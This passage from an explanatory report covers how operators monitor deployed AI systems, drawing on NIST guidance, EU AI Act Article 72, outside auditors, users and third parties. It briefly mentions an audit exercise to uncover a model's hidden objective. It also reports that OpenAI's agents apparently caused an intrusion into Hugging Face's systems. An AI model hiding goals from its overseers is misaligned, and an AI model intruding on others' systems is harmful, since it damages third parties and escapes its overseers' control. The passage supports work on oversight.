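| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Does it delete personal data when the law requires it? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Does it refuse some groups of customers more often? |

Operational and compliance monitoring got the least attention in both the workshops and the papers. Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the papers, while a larger share of the papers covered security. People seemed more worried about how to monitor functionality than about what to monitor, but for compliance they seemed more worried about what to monitor.

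Several complaints match problems described earlier. Participants said they lacked good reference data for judging outputs and needed baselines and thresholds to decide when to act. One said the uncertainty in monitoring results was "in fact, ignored". Another said the plan for what to do after a monitor detected an anomaly was unclear, which is a reason to name who will respond before switching the monitor on.

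For the two smaller workshops, NIST invited people who already knew the subject, and the literature review covered papers only up to June 2025. The publication is good evidence that specialists find these problems hard. It doesn't measure how many operators have them, how many monitor the effects of their systems, or which methods work.

### What NIST's framework and EU law require

NIST also publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI, released in January 2023. Measure 2.4 in the *AI RMF Core* (2023) says that operators should monitor the "functionality and behavior of the AI system and its components" in production. The mention of components is useful because a check on the whole assistant can miss a failed memory. But the shop could meet this wording with a dashboard of success codes.

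Other items in the framework come closer to evidence of effect. Measure 1.2 calls for regular assessment of whether existing controls are effective. Measure 2.13 calls for an evaluation of the metrics and testing processes themselves, which a sabotage test could provide. NIST's *Manage*, part of a companion playbook, says somebody should determine whether the system "achieves its intended purpose" and whether its development or deployment should proceed. None requires an operator to compare outcomes with and without a component. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

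The European Union's AI Act is binding. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Providers are the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. They must also have a written monitoring plan. *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reproduces the amended text. A shop's support assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

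The European Union changed the dates in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General start date of the Act, which the amendment left in place |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
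| 2 December 2027 | Requirements start for listed high-risk uses, such as some kinds of biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements start for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The amendment postponed the high-risk requirements but not Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in an unofficial policy tracker, lists the article as having applied since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in one group of regulated products. If that is right, these providers already need a way to monitor compliance with requirements that start two years later. The Act exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the requirements start, unless their design later changes significantly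 or they are intended for public authorities. Many systems in use today may therefore never come under Article 72.

Article 72 comes closer than Measure 2.4 to requiring evidence of effect, because it covers performance over a system's lifetime and some of the Act's requirements concern accuracy and robustness. But it still measures success by compliance. The provider may use data from the businesses that operate its systems or from "other sources", but the article doesn't require the evidence to be independent of the system or the monitor to be tested. The Commission could recommend both in its guidance.

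### Observers in other organizations

An operator's own staff may share its mistaken beliefs and its interest in good results. One workshop participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring after so many compliance failures. People outside the organization share fewer of these beliefs and interests, but they usually see less of its operations.

**Outside auditors** can work out for themselves what counts as success if they get enough access. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. Participants added that outside evaluations are often one-off, so they can't replace a daily check. Auditors may also depend on the operator for payment or permission to publish, as METR did with OpenAI.

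NIST's framework accepts either independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. *Measure*, the measurement section of NIST's playbook, suggests checking that assessors have the independence and resources they need. The EU's amended AI Act allows but doesn't require the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to appoint independent external auditors for the systems it supervises. These include systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they run on.

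**Users** are good at noticing widespread failures that affect them directly. Suppose one customer in five complains when a refund doesn't arrive. The chance of at least one complaint is 67% if 5 refunds fail and 99% if 20 fail. But customers can't complain about a policy they don't know exists, and few would report a refund that was too large. People also may not report a problem if reporting is too much work or they don't know they can, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues. The shop can help by putting a "my refund hasn't arrived" button next to each promised refund, and by having someone count the reports instead of handling each one as a separate case.

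**Affected third parties** may never have used the system. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had likely caused it. This order of events doesn't establish what OpenAI's monitors had recorded by the time of the disclosure, or whether anyone had read those records.

Third parties' records are highly independent because third parties run their own computers and have their own reasons to look for trouble. But these records are a poor substitute for internal checks, because third parties usually notice harm only after it has started and may not know whose system caused it. Workshop participants were also unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. An operator whose agents can act on other people's systems should therefore publish a contact address, have somebody read the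 reports, and keep records detailed enough to match each report to a particular agent and time.

### What a monitoring report should state

A line such as "Retriever: no problems in September" leaves out almost everything a reader needs to judge it. A more useful report for the shop could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Retriever 4.2 and monitor 1.3, both unchanged all month |
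| Period | 1 to 30 September; 28 of 30 daily runs completed |
| Conditions exercised | 140 questions in English, covering six policies that changed |
| Result | No outdated passages and no alarms |
| Test of the monitor | One planted outdated page; the alert reached the responsible employee in 20 minutes |
| Failures the monitor can't see | Outdated product pages, questions in other languages, and whether the model used the passage |
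| Detection of real failures | Unknown, because none came to light (0 of 0) |

The version matters because a monitor's detection rate can change when the component changes. The entry on unseen failures follows the framework's Measure 1.1, under which operators should document the risks they will not or cannot measure. The playbook adds that they should justify each omission and record the metrics they considered but didn't use.

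When a month turns up no outdated answers, a report that gives only the number of questions, 140, makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. If the questions were independent, the rule of three would put the true share of outdated answers below about 2%, with 95% confidence. But the retriever either picked up a policy change or didn't, so several questions about the same change add little evidence. With only six changes, the shop would have a 5% chance of seeing no outdated answers even if 39% of changes failed to get through.

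The two missing runs and their cause also belong in the report. If a server outage stopped the monitor, it may have stopped the index from updating as well, so a stale index was more likely on those two days than on the other 28.
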